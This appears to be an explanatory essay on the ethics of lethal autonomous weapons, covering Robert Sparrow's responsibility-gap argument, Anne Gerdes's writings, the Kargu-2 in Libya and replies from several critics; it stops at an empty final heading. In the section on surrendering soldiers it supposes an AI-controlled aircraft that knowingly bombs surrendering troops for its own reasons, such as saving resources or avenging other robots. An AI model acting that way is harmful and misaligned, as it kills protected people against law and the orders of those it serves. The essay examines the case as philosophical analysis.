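# Anne Gerdes on lethal autonomous weapon systems and responsibility gaps

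## The weapons and Robert Sparrow's responsibility-gap argument

Anne Gerdes is a professor at the University of Southern Denmark who works on the ethics of AI and robots. She has written twice about weapons that pick and attack their own targets, in a 2014 chapter on lethal autonomous robots and in a paper on responsibility gaps that she gave at a conference in 2016. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow makes the best-known argument that such weapons leave nobody responsible for the wrongs they cause.

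A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes a wrongful harm and no person can fairly take the moral blame. Its legal counterpart is the accountability gap, where no court could hold a person liable for the harm.

### In, on and out of the loop

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack human targets without further human intervention. Governments have struggled to agree on a definition, but under most definitions, no person chooses the target after activation.

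Writers usually classify these weapons by how much a human takes part in their operation. With a person in the loop, someone chooses each target and controls the attack, as the remote crew of an American Predator drone does. With a person on the loop, the machine does both while someone supervises and can step in. The usual example is Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. With people out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. The best-known candidate is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. Some critics think this scheme defines the loop too narrowly, since people still decide where to send a weapon and under what rules.

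It can also be hard to tell from outside how autonomous a weapon is. Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, to replace South Korean guards along the border with North Korea. In theory it can fire on a person without anyone's approval, but it is unclear whether it alerts an operator first in practice.

Much of the technology in LAWS is familiar, since armies have long used software to navigate, watch and track. LAWS cause alarm because they combine several features: software makes the decision to kill, the weapon can search for targets instead of waiting for an incoming threat, the targets are people, and the software learned from data how to recognise them instead of following rules written by a programmer.

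### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that waits over an area until there is something to attack, and it kills by exploding near its target. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) as an anti-personnel weapon that can operate with image-recognition software or under manual control.

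The STM Kargu-2 appeared in Libya's civil war in 2020. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo, wrote that remotely operated combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel added that the autonomous weapons needed no data link to an operator to attack. Commentators soon debated whether a robot had, for the first time, killed a person on its own.

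The panel had claimed less than that. The "or" in its wording leaves open which weapon attacked whom, and it attributed no particular death to a Kargu-2. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to losses of Pantsir air-defence systems. For its account of the fighting, it listed confidential military sources, reporting from the UN mission, published analyses and social media.

STM, the drone's manufacturer, denied that it had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the story, insisting in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkish forces have a clear procedure for issuing the final order. Both had an obvious interest in denying it. Unnamed Turkish military sources gave a more useful account in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international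 buzz over killer robots* (2021). They conceded that the Kargu-2 had seen action in Libya several times, but said it flew itself only as far as the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike.

The drone's presence in Libya is fairly certain, but an attack there without a human decision is possible but unproven, and may remain so. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) judged it "impossible to say" whether a true LAWS attack had taken place, in *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*. The drones would fit most definitions of LAWS if they could tell many kinds of target apart by subtle signs such as facial features, as STM advertised, but would be closer to a heat-seeking missile if they only locked on to moving shapes in a video. An observer on the ground could not have told the difference, and UNIDIR points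 out that a contractor's boasts about AI are often no more credible than an army's assurances that a human is always in charge.

The Libyan case raises a question that bears directly on Sparrow's argument. Retreating soldiers are lawful targets unless they surrender. Nasu suggests that software might register that a man has dropped his rifle, but could easily miss someone who is unconscious, or who wants to give up and cannot get rid of his weapon. Those would be failures of recognition, whereas Sparrow asks about the stranger case of a machine that recognises the surrender and attacks anyway.

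### The surrendering soldiers

In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the machine's orders. The machine fully understood the situation and acted for reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wanted to frighten onlookers or avenge other robots. None of these reasons justifies the act. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be put on trial when the machine does it.

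The stipulations matter because blame would be easy to assign for many wrongs involving LAWS. If an engineer programs a weapon to hunt civilians, or an operator sends it on an unlawful attack, that person is responsible for the crime and the weapon is just a tool. We can also blame someone whose carelessness leads to harm. A responsibility gap can open only when the weapon does something terrible although nobody connected with it intended the harm or was careless.

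Sparrow's puzzle also differs from what philosophers call the problem of many hands. When hundreds of people in a ministry or a company contribute to a disaster, it can be impossible to divide the blame fairly among them, though the group as a whole may still be responsible. Sparrow's puzzle would arise even if one person had built the aircraft and one officer had launched it.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

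1. A war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes, and for wrongful deaths above all.
2. The programmers cannot fairly bear it, because a system that learns from experience makes choices that they could neither control nor predict.
3. The commanding officer cannot fairly bear it, because the officer's orders influence the machine's choice of targets but do not determine it.
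4. The machine cannot bear it, because whoever is responsible must be a fitting object of punishment, and nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
5. No other candidate remains, so using such weapons in war is wrong.

The philosopher Michael Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, distinguishes this sort of claim from worries about proliferation or abuse by states, which depend on how events turn out. Better export controls would not answer Sparrow's claim. "In principle" slightly overstates his position, though, because he limits his verdict to the foreseeable future.

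Sparrow's first premise belongs to *jus in bello*, the rules for conduct within a war, which exist chiefly to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. He writes that killing people when nobody will answer for the decision means treating them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The rules must also apply to someone, because a duty to tell soldiers from civilians is empty if no one can break it. Without culprits there would be no prosecutions, and armies would probably behave worse. Sparrow accepts that every war brings some deaths for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, but he rejects weapons whose nature makes such deaths typical. On this view, anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because whoever lays them leaves it to chance who dies.

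Sparrow gives two reasons not to blame the programmers. First, the makers may have warned their customers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case whoever deploys it takes on the risk. Second, and more important to him, a sufficiently autonomous system acts on what it has learned from its surroundings as much as on its original program. Blaming its designers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

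Sparrow takes seriously the idea of holding the machine itself responsible. He supposes that one could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it. But he thinks punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy, or to remorse if the robot turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever meet that condition. If they did, they would be full moral agents, able to understand moral reasons, act on them and earn praise or blame. Losing them in battle would then be as grave as losing human soldiers, which would defeat the military purpose of building them.

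Sparrow thinks keeping a person in the loop would help for a while, since a human who approves each attack can answer for it. He expects this arrangement to break down because combat is getting faster than human reactions, an enemy can jam the radio link, and once one country fields weapons that need no approval, others will have a strong reason to follow. He also sees a weaker form of the same problem when a fighter pilot relies on a computer display to tell friend from foe before firing. If the display is wrong, it is not obvious that the pilot is to blame.

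### Child soldiers

Sparrow's argument can look contradictory because it treats the machine as independent enough to relieve its commander of responsibility, but not independent enough to carry any itself. He answers with the example of child soldiers, for whom he thinks both things are already true. Children who fight, as in Angola and Liberia, make their own decisions, so the adults who send them out do not fully control what they do. But the children do not grasp the moral weight of killing, and it would be wrong to punish them as adults. He says that no one is responsible when they kill civilians.

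What matters is that a child assassin *could* do otherwise, whatever the orders were. Reliability is irrelevant, and the child may even be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height.

Sparrow therefore describes a scale. At the bottom are things with little or no autonomy, such as a shell, and whoever set them going is responsible for what they do. At the top are full moral agents, who are responsible for their own actions. Children fall somewhere between, in a region without clear boundaries, and Sparrow expects advanced weapons to move up into this region and stay there. People tend to overlook the region and treat whatever falls in it as either a tool or a person.

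The comparison with child soldiers shows that the position is coherent, but it is weaker evidence that machines will occupy it. Children have desires and a partial understanding of what they are doing, and Sparrow has to assume that something comparable will be true of the weapons. He says outright that the responsibility gap is far from the only thing wrong with using child soldiers.

### Where the weight falls

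The general idea of a responsibility gap predates Sparrow's paper, which neither uses the phrase nor cites its source, Matthias (2004). That paper, *The responsibility gap*, discusses learning machines of every kind. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator is responsible for what a machine does. Matthias argues that they can no longer, even in principle, predict the behaviour of machines built on neural networks or similar methods, so neither can bear responsibility for it. Society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

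Sparrow does not think unpredictability alone excuses a commander. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells will land in the wrong place and is responsible when they do. Sparrow concedes that the same rule could cover autonomous weapons if autonomy meant only that they sometimes surprise their users. He applies it to the autonomous weapons of his day, including an American munition designed to search 33 square miles for targets such as missile launchers and armoured vehicles. His concern is with weapons that have something like beliefs and desires, revise them as they operate, and therefore really choose. A weapon can easily be a LAWS without these capacities. On the more modest account of what the Kargu-2 can do, it falls under the same rule as artillery.

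Sparrow's argument depends most on its premise about the commanding officer. Few people would hold the weapon itself responsible. The programmers' warning to their customers excuses them only because it passes responsibility to whoever deploys the weapon. Armed forces already hold the commanding officer responsible, and Sparrow agrees that this is fair for every weapon that existed when he wrote. He therefore has to show that it becomes unfair at some level of autonomy.

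Sparrow argues only that if the machines are really choosing their own targets, we cannot hold the officer responsible for the deaths. He does not say how autonomous a machine must be before it really chooses. He admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" disobey must remain "somewhat mysterious", because free will is too large a subject for the paper. His argument relies on the principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. In a note he calls this an oversimplification, since other people can share responsibility by assisting the agent or by creating the circumstances in which it acts.

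Sparrow also grants that an army could decree that the officer will answer for whatever the weapon does. Someone would then be responsible for the soldiers' deaths, but the officer would sometimes be punished for acts that he or she could not control. Sparrow therefore concludes that deploying these weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

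## What Anne Gerdes argues about autonomous weapons

Gerdes agrees with Sparrow that someone must be answerable for deaths in war, but unlike him, she is willing to let machines carry part of the responsibility in some other settings. Both claims come from *Ethical Issues Concerning Lethal Autonomous Robots in Warfare* (2014), a chapter in the proceedings of a conference on robots and philosophy in Aarhus. Its published abstract gives her conclusions but little of her reasoning. Her views on whether a machine could be a moral agent are better documented, because she and Peter Øhrstrøm of Aalborg University developed them at length in a paper that does not discuss weapons. The research areas that the University of Southern Denmark lists for her include AI in healthcare, privacy and roboethics, but not weapons.

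The 2014 chapter opens with soldiers' relationships with robots. Gerdes observes that soldiers bond with their technology, though a machine without thoughts and feelings of its own seems a poor partner for a relationship. They may sometimes even have good reasons to prefer a robot to a human, she notes, but she questions whether this supports introducing LAWS. Her doubt is well placed, because a soldier's attachment to a machine does not change what the machine does to people on the other side.

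### What the victims are owed

Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant make autonomy a condition of moral agency. On their view, a being is responsible for what it does only if it can govern itself by reason. Gerdes thinks this condition is hard to apply when people act through complex technology, and that in some settings it is worth distributing moral responsibility between the human and the artificial agent.

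She does not extend this to war. She argues that in war we must be able to hold individuals responsible to acknowledge the *Würde* (dignity) of the victims. Kant used the word for a worth that has no price and that nothing else can replace.

Her abstract contains no example, but two cases illustrate the contrast. Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic program together miss a tumour. Saying that the program was partly responsible may be useful if the hospital mainly wants to find the fault and prevent a repeat. Now suppose a drone kills a child, and an army tells the parents that the drone bore a large part of the responsibility, which means that no person will ever answer to them for that part.

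This is close to Sparrow's point that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. But Sparrow's reason for not blaming the machine concerns punishment, while Gerdes's concerns the victims. Her reason could therefore still hold even if a weapon turned out to be partly responsible in some sense.

The argument sets a demand but does not by itself establish a responsibility gap. An army could meet the demand by holding the commanding officer responsible, if that were fair. Sparrow adds the premise that it would be unfair. In her abstract, Gerdes does not say whether she accepts that premise, call for a ban, or set out what human control over a weapon would have to involve.

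An army could also meet Gerdes's demand in name only. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, warn of this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They use information theory to estimate how much a person contributes, on average, to what a partly automated system does, and find that the human share is often low even when the person performs major functions. Such a person may end up as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that he or she could hardly have prevented. Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility, which is not the same as blame. Still, their result suggests that Gerdes should also require the individual who answers for a death to have had real influence over it.

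One could also question why responsibility in war must fall on individuals. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), Seumas Miller argues that collective responsibility could help with the responsibility gap. Whether this would satisfy Gerdes depends on what the collective is. Individuals would still answer to the victims if each member of a targeting team were responsible for a part in the decision, but not if only "the army" were responsible.

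### How much dignity can support

Arguments from dignity have met resistance, some of it from Sparrow himself. In *Robots and respect*, he examines the claim that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity. He concludes that its strongest form works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just the means by which the people who gave the order kill, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention, much as convention makes some gestures insulting. Sparrow thinks even this weaker basis justifies demanding a prohibition.

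Gerdes's version avoids some of this difficulty. For her, the affront is that no person can answer for the killing, so she need not decide whether the robot or its user did it. But her argument therefore depends on whether a person can fairly answer for it, which Sparrow and his critics dispute.

Leonard Kahn, a philosopher at Loyola University New Orleans, raises a more general problem. People who want to prohibit LAWS on grounds of dignity need to name a feature that all LAWS and no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity. He thinks they have not agreed on one. The absence of an answerable individual looks like a poor candidate. An ordinary artillery strike can also leave no one answerable if nobody finds out who ordered it, and a commander who knowingly sent a LAWS against civilians may still be answerable for the attack. Gerdes's argument most directly supports a rule that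 no one should use a weapon unless an identifiable person will answer for the deaths. Whether any LAWS could satisfy that rule is a separate question.

### A moral Turing test

In the middle of the chapter, Gerdes proposes a "Moral Military Turing Test" to approach the problem of programming a machine to behave morally. It adapts Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a computer passes if a human questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm introduced a civilian version in *Preliminary Reflections on a Moral Turing* (2013) and developed it in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test* (2015).

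Their test is whether a robot's actions meet at least the ethical standards that people normally accept. Passing for human would be too easy, because humans often behave badly, so their preferred version, taken from the philosopher Colin Allen and his colleagues, compares agents and favors the one that acts well more reliably across a range of situations.

Passing the moral Turing test would not make a robot a moral agent. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm separate ethical reasoning, which a machine might do by calculation, from ethical decision-making. A decision-maker has its own interests and can choose to follow them even when morality forbids it. Sparrow's imagined aircraft, which might bomb surrendering soldiers to avenge other robots, is a decision-maker by this standard. A robot could pass the test without being one, because it needs only a *representation* of free choice, some way of modelling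 the fact that more than one future is open.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, may say that good behaviour is enough, but Gerdes and Øhrstrøm note that most moral philosophers disagree. Aristotle distinguished being good from merely acting well, and Kant cared whether a person acts from duty. They also borrow a scale of ethical agents from the philosopher James Moor. It starts with machines that have ethical effects, such as the robot jockeys that spared boys from riding in Qatar's camel races. It then moves up to systems designed to avoid bad outcomes, like a cash machine that blocks suspicious withdrawals, and then to machines that can reason about ethics within a narrow field. The scale ends with full ethical agents, which have free will, consciousness and intentions, and can therefore be held responsible.

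On this account, a robot would need mental states to be a full ethical agent, and Moor regards such robots as pure speculation. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, like Sparrow, conclude that a machine cannot take the blame, but their grounds are broader than his point about suffering. Their position is also slightly hard to reconcile with the 2014 chapter. If only full ethical agents can be responsible, it is unclear what part of the responsibility a present-day machine could take on, even in a hospital. The two texts are consistent if the machine's share is something weaker than the blame we direct at people.

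### Making obligation computable

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm next ask how to build a robot that could pass the test. In a top-down design, the builders turn an ethical theory into rules. In one system they describe, by Michael Anderson and colleagues, the program evaluates up to seven duties that may bear on an act, including keeping faith, repairing past wrongs and avoiding harm. It multiplies intensity, duration and probability for each duty, then adds up the results. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from experience with guidance, and a hybrid design combines the two approaches.

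Gerdes calls the hybrid approach promising in the 2014 chapter, but in the 2015 paper she and Øhrstrøm find it "rather futuristic for the time being" and put more hope in top-down rules for restricted domains. Both texts predate large language models, which pick up patterns of moral reasoning from human writing without anyone formalising a theory first. The texts' survey of the engineering options is therefore dated, but their claims about inner states and responsibility do not depend on it.

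Gerdes and Øhrstrøm base the central theory of their 2015 paper on the work of Arthur Prior, a logician who wanted to derive obligations formally. Prior held that a person's true present obligation would follow from a complete description of the situation and a complete set of moral rules, but nobody has either. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that a robot can reason morally only within a limited field, using rules that someone has selected for it.

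Gerdes and Øhrstrøm sketch the logic with a few operators. Fp means that p will be the case, and an added number shows when. M means "it is possible that", N "it is necessary that" and O "it is obligatory that". An agent with a real choice faces a branching future, in which MFp and MF¬p are both true, while NFp and NF¬p are both false. One of the two outcomes will occur, but neither has to. Further principles connect obligation to possibility, such as OFp → MFp, which means that whatever is obligatory must be possible. They leave open which of these principles to adopt.

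Prior also refused to define obligation as whatever has the best total consequences. He thought "total consequences" had no clear meaning, because the future depends partly on what other free agents will choose. A weapon that weighed military gain against civilian deaths would face the same problem, because the outcome would depend partly on the enemy's choices.

### Detective Spooner's rescue

The paper's main example comes from the film *I, Robot* (2004). After a car accident at a river, Detective Spooner is trying to save a twelve-year-old girl from drowning. A robot computes that he is more likely to survive than she is and rescues him. The girl dies, and Spooner hates robots from then on.

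In the notation above, let p be "the robot has pulled Spooner out". When the robot reaches the water, MFp and MF¬p are both true, because it could go to either person. Suppose its programmers have told it to save whoever has the better chance. That rule yields OFp, so the robot swims to Spooner. Since the rescue is possible, this obligation satisfies the principle linking obligation to possibility.

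Gerdes and Øhrstrøm show that different moral theories would approve of Spooner's rescue. Saving him was the best available choice judged by its consequences. It also passes the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits a harm as a side effect of doing good even when it would forbid the same harm as a means. The girl's death was not the means of saving Spooner. Yet Spooner is certain that a human would have tried to save her despite the poor odds, and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think he has a point.

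Gerdes and Øhrstrøm draw on the Danish thinker K. E. Løgstrup, who held that our lives are always partly in one another's hands, and that this dependence creates a demand to act for the other person's sake, here and now. Following a rule or calculating correctly is not enough to meet that demand. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm infer that every formal system of ethics will give unacceptable results in some situation, and that human ethics therefore goes beyond anything a machine could implement.

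The example does not support a conclusion this strong. It is not obvious that the robot chose wrongly, since emergency crews also send help where it is most likely to save a life. Løgstrup's demand does not settle whom to save either, because Spooner and the girl both depended on the robot. If children should come first, a programmer can add that rule, and the robot would then go to the girl by the same logic.

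Gerdes and Øhrstrøm would expect the amended system to fail somewhere else, and they write that such revisions may go on indefinitely. That is plausible, but they admit that humans are in the same position, since nobody knows all the facts or all the rules. Humans still have one advantage, which is the ability to notice that a rule has produced something monstrous and to set the rule aside. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm do not rule out that machines could gain this ability too, and they suggest adding trust-related components that would let a system learn from experience.

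Applied to weapons, the argument is strongest in cases the rules don't settle. The law already forbids attacking soldiers who have clearly surrendered, so a machine that strictly followed its rules would spare the men in Sparrow's example. Judgment matters more when a soldier wants to surrender but cannot get rid of his rifle.

### Practical wisdom

Aristotle called this kind of judgment *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. It is the ability, which people build up through experience, to see what a particular situation calls for. In the 2014 chapter, Gerdes doubts that phronesis is "at all computationally tractable". In a 2016 talk, *The Role of Phronēsis in Robot Ethics*, she allows that engineers may eventually build a robot that behaves as if it had practical wisdom. She argues that the robot still would not count as an ethical agent, because phronesis is "presumably" not something a machine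 can compute.

The argument depends heavily on that "presumably". If the robot's conduct were indistinguishable from a wise person's, its behaviour could not show that it lacked wisdom, so the claim would have to rest on its inner states. The distinction would then affect who is blamed much more than who is killed.

Defenders of autonomous weapons press this second point. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* criticises supporters of a ban for mostly ignoring the possible moral gains, and draws on the roboticist Ronald Arkin's case for weapons with built-in ethical limits. A weapon that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do would be an improvement whether or not it was wise. Gerdes could answer with her claim about dignity, since even a very careful weapon would sometimes kill wrongly, and those victims too would be owed someone who takes responsibility for their deaths. But she would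 have to explain why this outweighs the lives saved.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who cite the 2015 paper, object to using a Turing test for this purpose at all. They argue in *Against the moral Turing test* (2016) that such a test is not enough to evaluate an autonomous system. They would prefer verification, in which designers make the system transparent and have it explicitly represent the norms behind its decisions. This is attractive for weapons because investigators who can see which norm led to a strike can start looking for the person who put it there. They could not learn from a good test score why a particular attack went wrong.

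### The responsibility-gap paper and its readers

Gerdes presented *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Responsibility Gaps* (2016), a ten-page peer-reviewed paper, at the International Association for Computing and Philosophy's annual meeting in Ferrara. *Philosophy Study* published a version in May 2018. The title suggests a narrower subject than that of the 2014 chapter. It centres on responsibility and doesn't mention robots as companions or a moral test. The university's record of the conference paper has no abstract, so it would be guesswork to say whether Gerdes had changed her mind, or what she concluded about Sparrow's premises, human control or a ban.

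Kevin Schieman, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who rejects the responsibility gap, summarises Sparrow's argument in *The Soldier's Share* and then cites Gerdes among the sources for "others like it". He evidently places her on Sparrow's side of the debate, which is consistent with the 2014 chapter, where she insists on individual responsibility in war.

The works Schieman cites alongside Gerdes address related but different problems. They include Peter Asaro's article on human rights and the dehumanisation of lethal decisions, a Human Rights Watch report on the lack of accountability for killer robots, and Isaac Taylor's work on group agency and the military-industrial complex. Someone could accept one of these arguments while rejecting another. Schieman does not discuss Gerdes's reasoning separately, so his citation does not show which premises she holds.

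## Whether people can be held responsible for what the weapon does

Most of Sparrow's critics think that some person, usually the commander, can fairly be held responsible for what the weapon does, though they disagree about why. A smaller group accepts that sometimes nobody can be, but doubts that this is a reason to reject the weapons. Few of the critics want to blame the weapon itself.

### The commander's control

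Sparrow excuses the commander because orders influence a truly autonomous weapon without determining its choices. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control, but argues that the commander has enough of it. On his definition, a person controls whether an outcome occurs if three things are true:

1. There is an order that the person can give.
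2. If the person gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
3. If the person did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

This is a demanding standard, since an order that only makes a bombing more likely does not meet it. A commander meets it by ordering a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time. Suppose the commander instead orders a weapon to patrol a large region without radio contact and attack legitimate targets. The weapon finds a target and bombs it, but in similar situations it might have bombed a different target or none. The commander therefore does not control whether this target is hit, but does control a broader outcome, in which the weapon is deployed and bombs either something or nothing. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and controlling it amounts to controlling a risk.

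He gives two examples to show that this can be enough. In the first, a killer with two victims starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot control which one dies, but is plainly responsible. The killer also has bad intentions, which a commander may not have, so the second example leaves them out. The leader of a mountain rescue team, knowing the danger, sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader wanted both to live and may have done nothing blameworthy, but still has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise.

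Himmelreich applies the same reasoning to Sparrow's surrendering soldiers. Whether the weapon fails to detect the surrender or detects it and attacks anyway, the commander took that risk by sending the weapon. The risk was foreseeable, because everyone knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong people, and armies test them before use. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) likewise holds that the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors.

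This shows that the commander has some control, but less than it first appears, because "something or nothing" covers every possibility once the weapon is deployed. The commander controls only the decision to deploy it. Sparrow argued that making this decision does not render officers responsible for the deaths, and Himmelreich partly agrees. He holds the commander responsible for taking the risk but, strictly speaking, not for the bombing of these particular men. He also says that control is only part of what makes someone responsible, and that responsibility may mean answerability, a duty to explain and justify oneself, without blame.

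Gerdes might accept this, though a prosecutor would need more. She does not say in her abstract that holding individuals responsible must involve blame, so it might be enough for her if an officer had to explain to the relatives why the risk was justified.

### Command responsibility

Schieman replies to Sparrow by pointing to the military hierarchy, in which soldiers kill for a political community and always share responsibility with those who direct them. If Sparrow were right that nobody else is responsible for what an autonomous agent does, then no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war. The law recognises this shared responsibility in the doctrine of command responsibility, under which commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish.

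Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her family. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman holds Green fully to blame, but he also blames the superiors who left him on duty. He sees a parallel with a capable weapon that lacks moral understanding, since whoever deploys it should know what it cannot do.

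The precedent for the machines themselves is the US Navy's Captor mine, which entered service in the late 1970s. Aircraft dropped it into the sea, where it listened for passing vessels and released a torpedo when it picked up the sound of a Soviet attack submarine. Schieman argues that the Navy was responsible even though no one chose the individual target, because it decided where and when to lay the mines and how much danger to merchant ships it would accept. He thinks commanders should restrict more intelligent weapons in the same way, and compares these weapons to teenagers, whom the law allows less freedom than their apparent abilities might suggest. He is inclined to say "so much the worse for fairness" if it is unfair to make officers carry this burden.

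Neither example quite fits Sparrow's case. The Captor is one of the older weapons for which he already holds commanders responsible, and Green's superiors ignored clear warnings. An officer who had tested a weapon, confined it to a suitable area and seen no sign of trouble would be in a very different position.

Some also doubt whether a doctrine made for human subordinates can apply to machines. Ann-Katrien Oimann of Belgium's Royal Military Academy lists several difficulties in her survey of the debate, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023). Commanders train their soldiers, but other people largely determine how a weapon behaves. The weapon's software also has to deal with chaotic surroundings and an enemy's unpredictable moves, so it is hard to say how much a commander ought to have known. Officers might then take the blame merely because of their place in the chain of command. Some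 lawyers add that the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and that a machine cannot commit one.

The title of Alessandra Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023) refers to this problem, but Spadaro, a lawyer at Utrecht University, still finds the doctrine useful for defining what a superior must do to prevent war crimes. Oimann, who examines the case law on how much control a superior needs in *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps* (2023), does not dismiss the doctrine either. She and the psychologist Adriana Salatino later concluded that it looks sound in theory but worrying in practice. They call for caution but do not think the worries rule it out (Oimann and Salatino, 2025).

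The doctrine is most persuasive as a source of duties. It can require an officer to learn a weapon's limits and keep it out of places where those limits would be deadly, and it gives grounds for blaming an officer who fails to do so. It is much less helpful in explaining why we should blame an officer who did both.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Perhaps such an officer could agree beforehand to take the blame, which would answer Sparrow's complaint that it is unfair to punish people for what they could not control. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do, even if only this prior agreement connects that person to the harm.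 The person takes on this burden in exchange for the prestige of the office.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard developed a related idea, the "moral gambit", in 2022. The people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may do things nobody can predict. They accept responsibility for those things in advance, hoping they never happen. They must do so willingly and understand the system well, and the armed forces must support them with audits and a procedure for correcting mistakes.

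Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal systems, such as a weapon meant to disable equipment. With a lethal one, the person accepting responsibility would be gambling with other people's lives. Their proposal therefore does not close the responsibility gap for LAWS, and they conclude that nobody should use them.

Consent may make it fairer to punish the officer, but it is less clear that consent makes the officer responsible. If someone agrees to serve a friend's prison sentence, the friend still committed the crime. Oimann groups the blank check and the gambit with compensation schemes and strict liability, which makes people liable even when they are not at fault. She argues that such arrangements can settle who is liable for the harm but cannot satisfy the victims' resentment, because they do not provide the right person to punish.

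Bartlomiej Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that armies would honour the arrangement. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished no one. Chomanski thinks the incentives make this outcome typical. He cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that American commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, even though an investigation may call their own judgment into question. Damage from a non-lethal weapon would attract even less attention.

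He also sees a danger that, if the system did work, officers who had accepted responsibility in advance might hold back a weapon that would have saved lives. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration similarly say it approves drugs too slowly because people blame it for a dangerous drug but not for deaths caused by delay. Chomanski does not think either problem is a reason to abandon the gambit.

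The Kabul strike is especially awkward evidence against the gambit because people chose the target. It shows that an army can fail to hold anyone to account even when people made every important decision. This is also a problem for Gerdes, because a rule that an identifiable person must answer for each death would do little for the victims' families if the army never asked that person to answer.

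### Sharing responsibility

Seumas Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, to be unpredictable are morally responsible if it causes unjust harm, whether or not they have agreed to accept responsibility. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information are jointly responsible with them. He appeals to the precautionary principle, under which people should hold back when they do not understand how a technology might cause harm. If a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one and no controller can stop the attack, those who ignored the principle when they deployed it are, other things being equal, responsible for the deaths.

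Matthias treats unpredictability as a reason to excuse people, whereas Miller treats it as a reason to blame them if they knew about it. Miller's view seems right when the risk was large and the need was small.

Oimann rejects the worry that spreading responsibility over so many people leaves each with hardly any, because there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide up. Ordinary air strikes already involve many people. She cites Merel Ekelhof's research on an F-16 attacking a military base with GPS-guided bombs. Other personnel plan the mission and validate the target before take-off, and the pilot's main job is to fly to where the bombs can reach the target.

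Several other works also look to the group, including *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), a paper from the US Naval Academy. Sven Nyholm, whose view Oimann also discusses, compares a military robot to a child who does much of the gardening, but at a parent's suggestion and under the parent's supervision. Sparrow drew the opposite lesson from child soldiers. The two cases differ mostly in supervision, and nobody supervises a weapon that is out of contact over a battlefield.

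Oimann thinks many of these replies answer a different question. People who believe in the gap want to know who is responsible, after the event, for a particular use of the weapon. An engineer's responsibility for the design doesn't settle this, just as a rifle maker's duty to build a safe rifle doesn't settle who is responsible for a shooting. She admits that LAWS blur the line between design and use, because developers make some targeting decisions that users used to make.

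This objection has less force against Miller than against most, since he puts the decision to deploy first. But his argument covers people who knew or should have known that they were taking an unacceptable risk. If the risk was small, well understood and worth taking, it is harder to see what the people who took it did wrong, whether jointly or alone.

### Whether the gap matters

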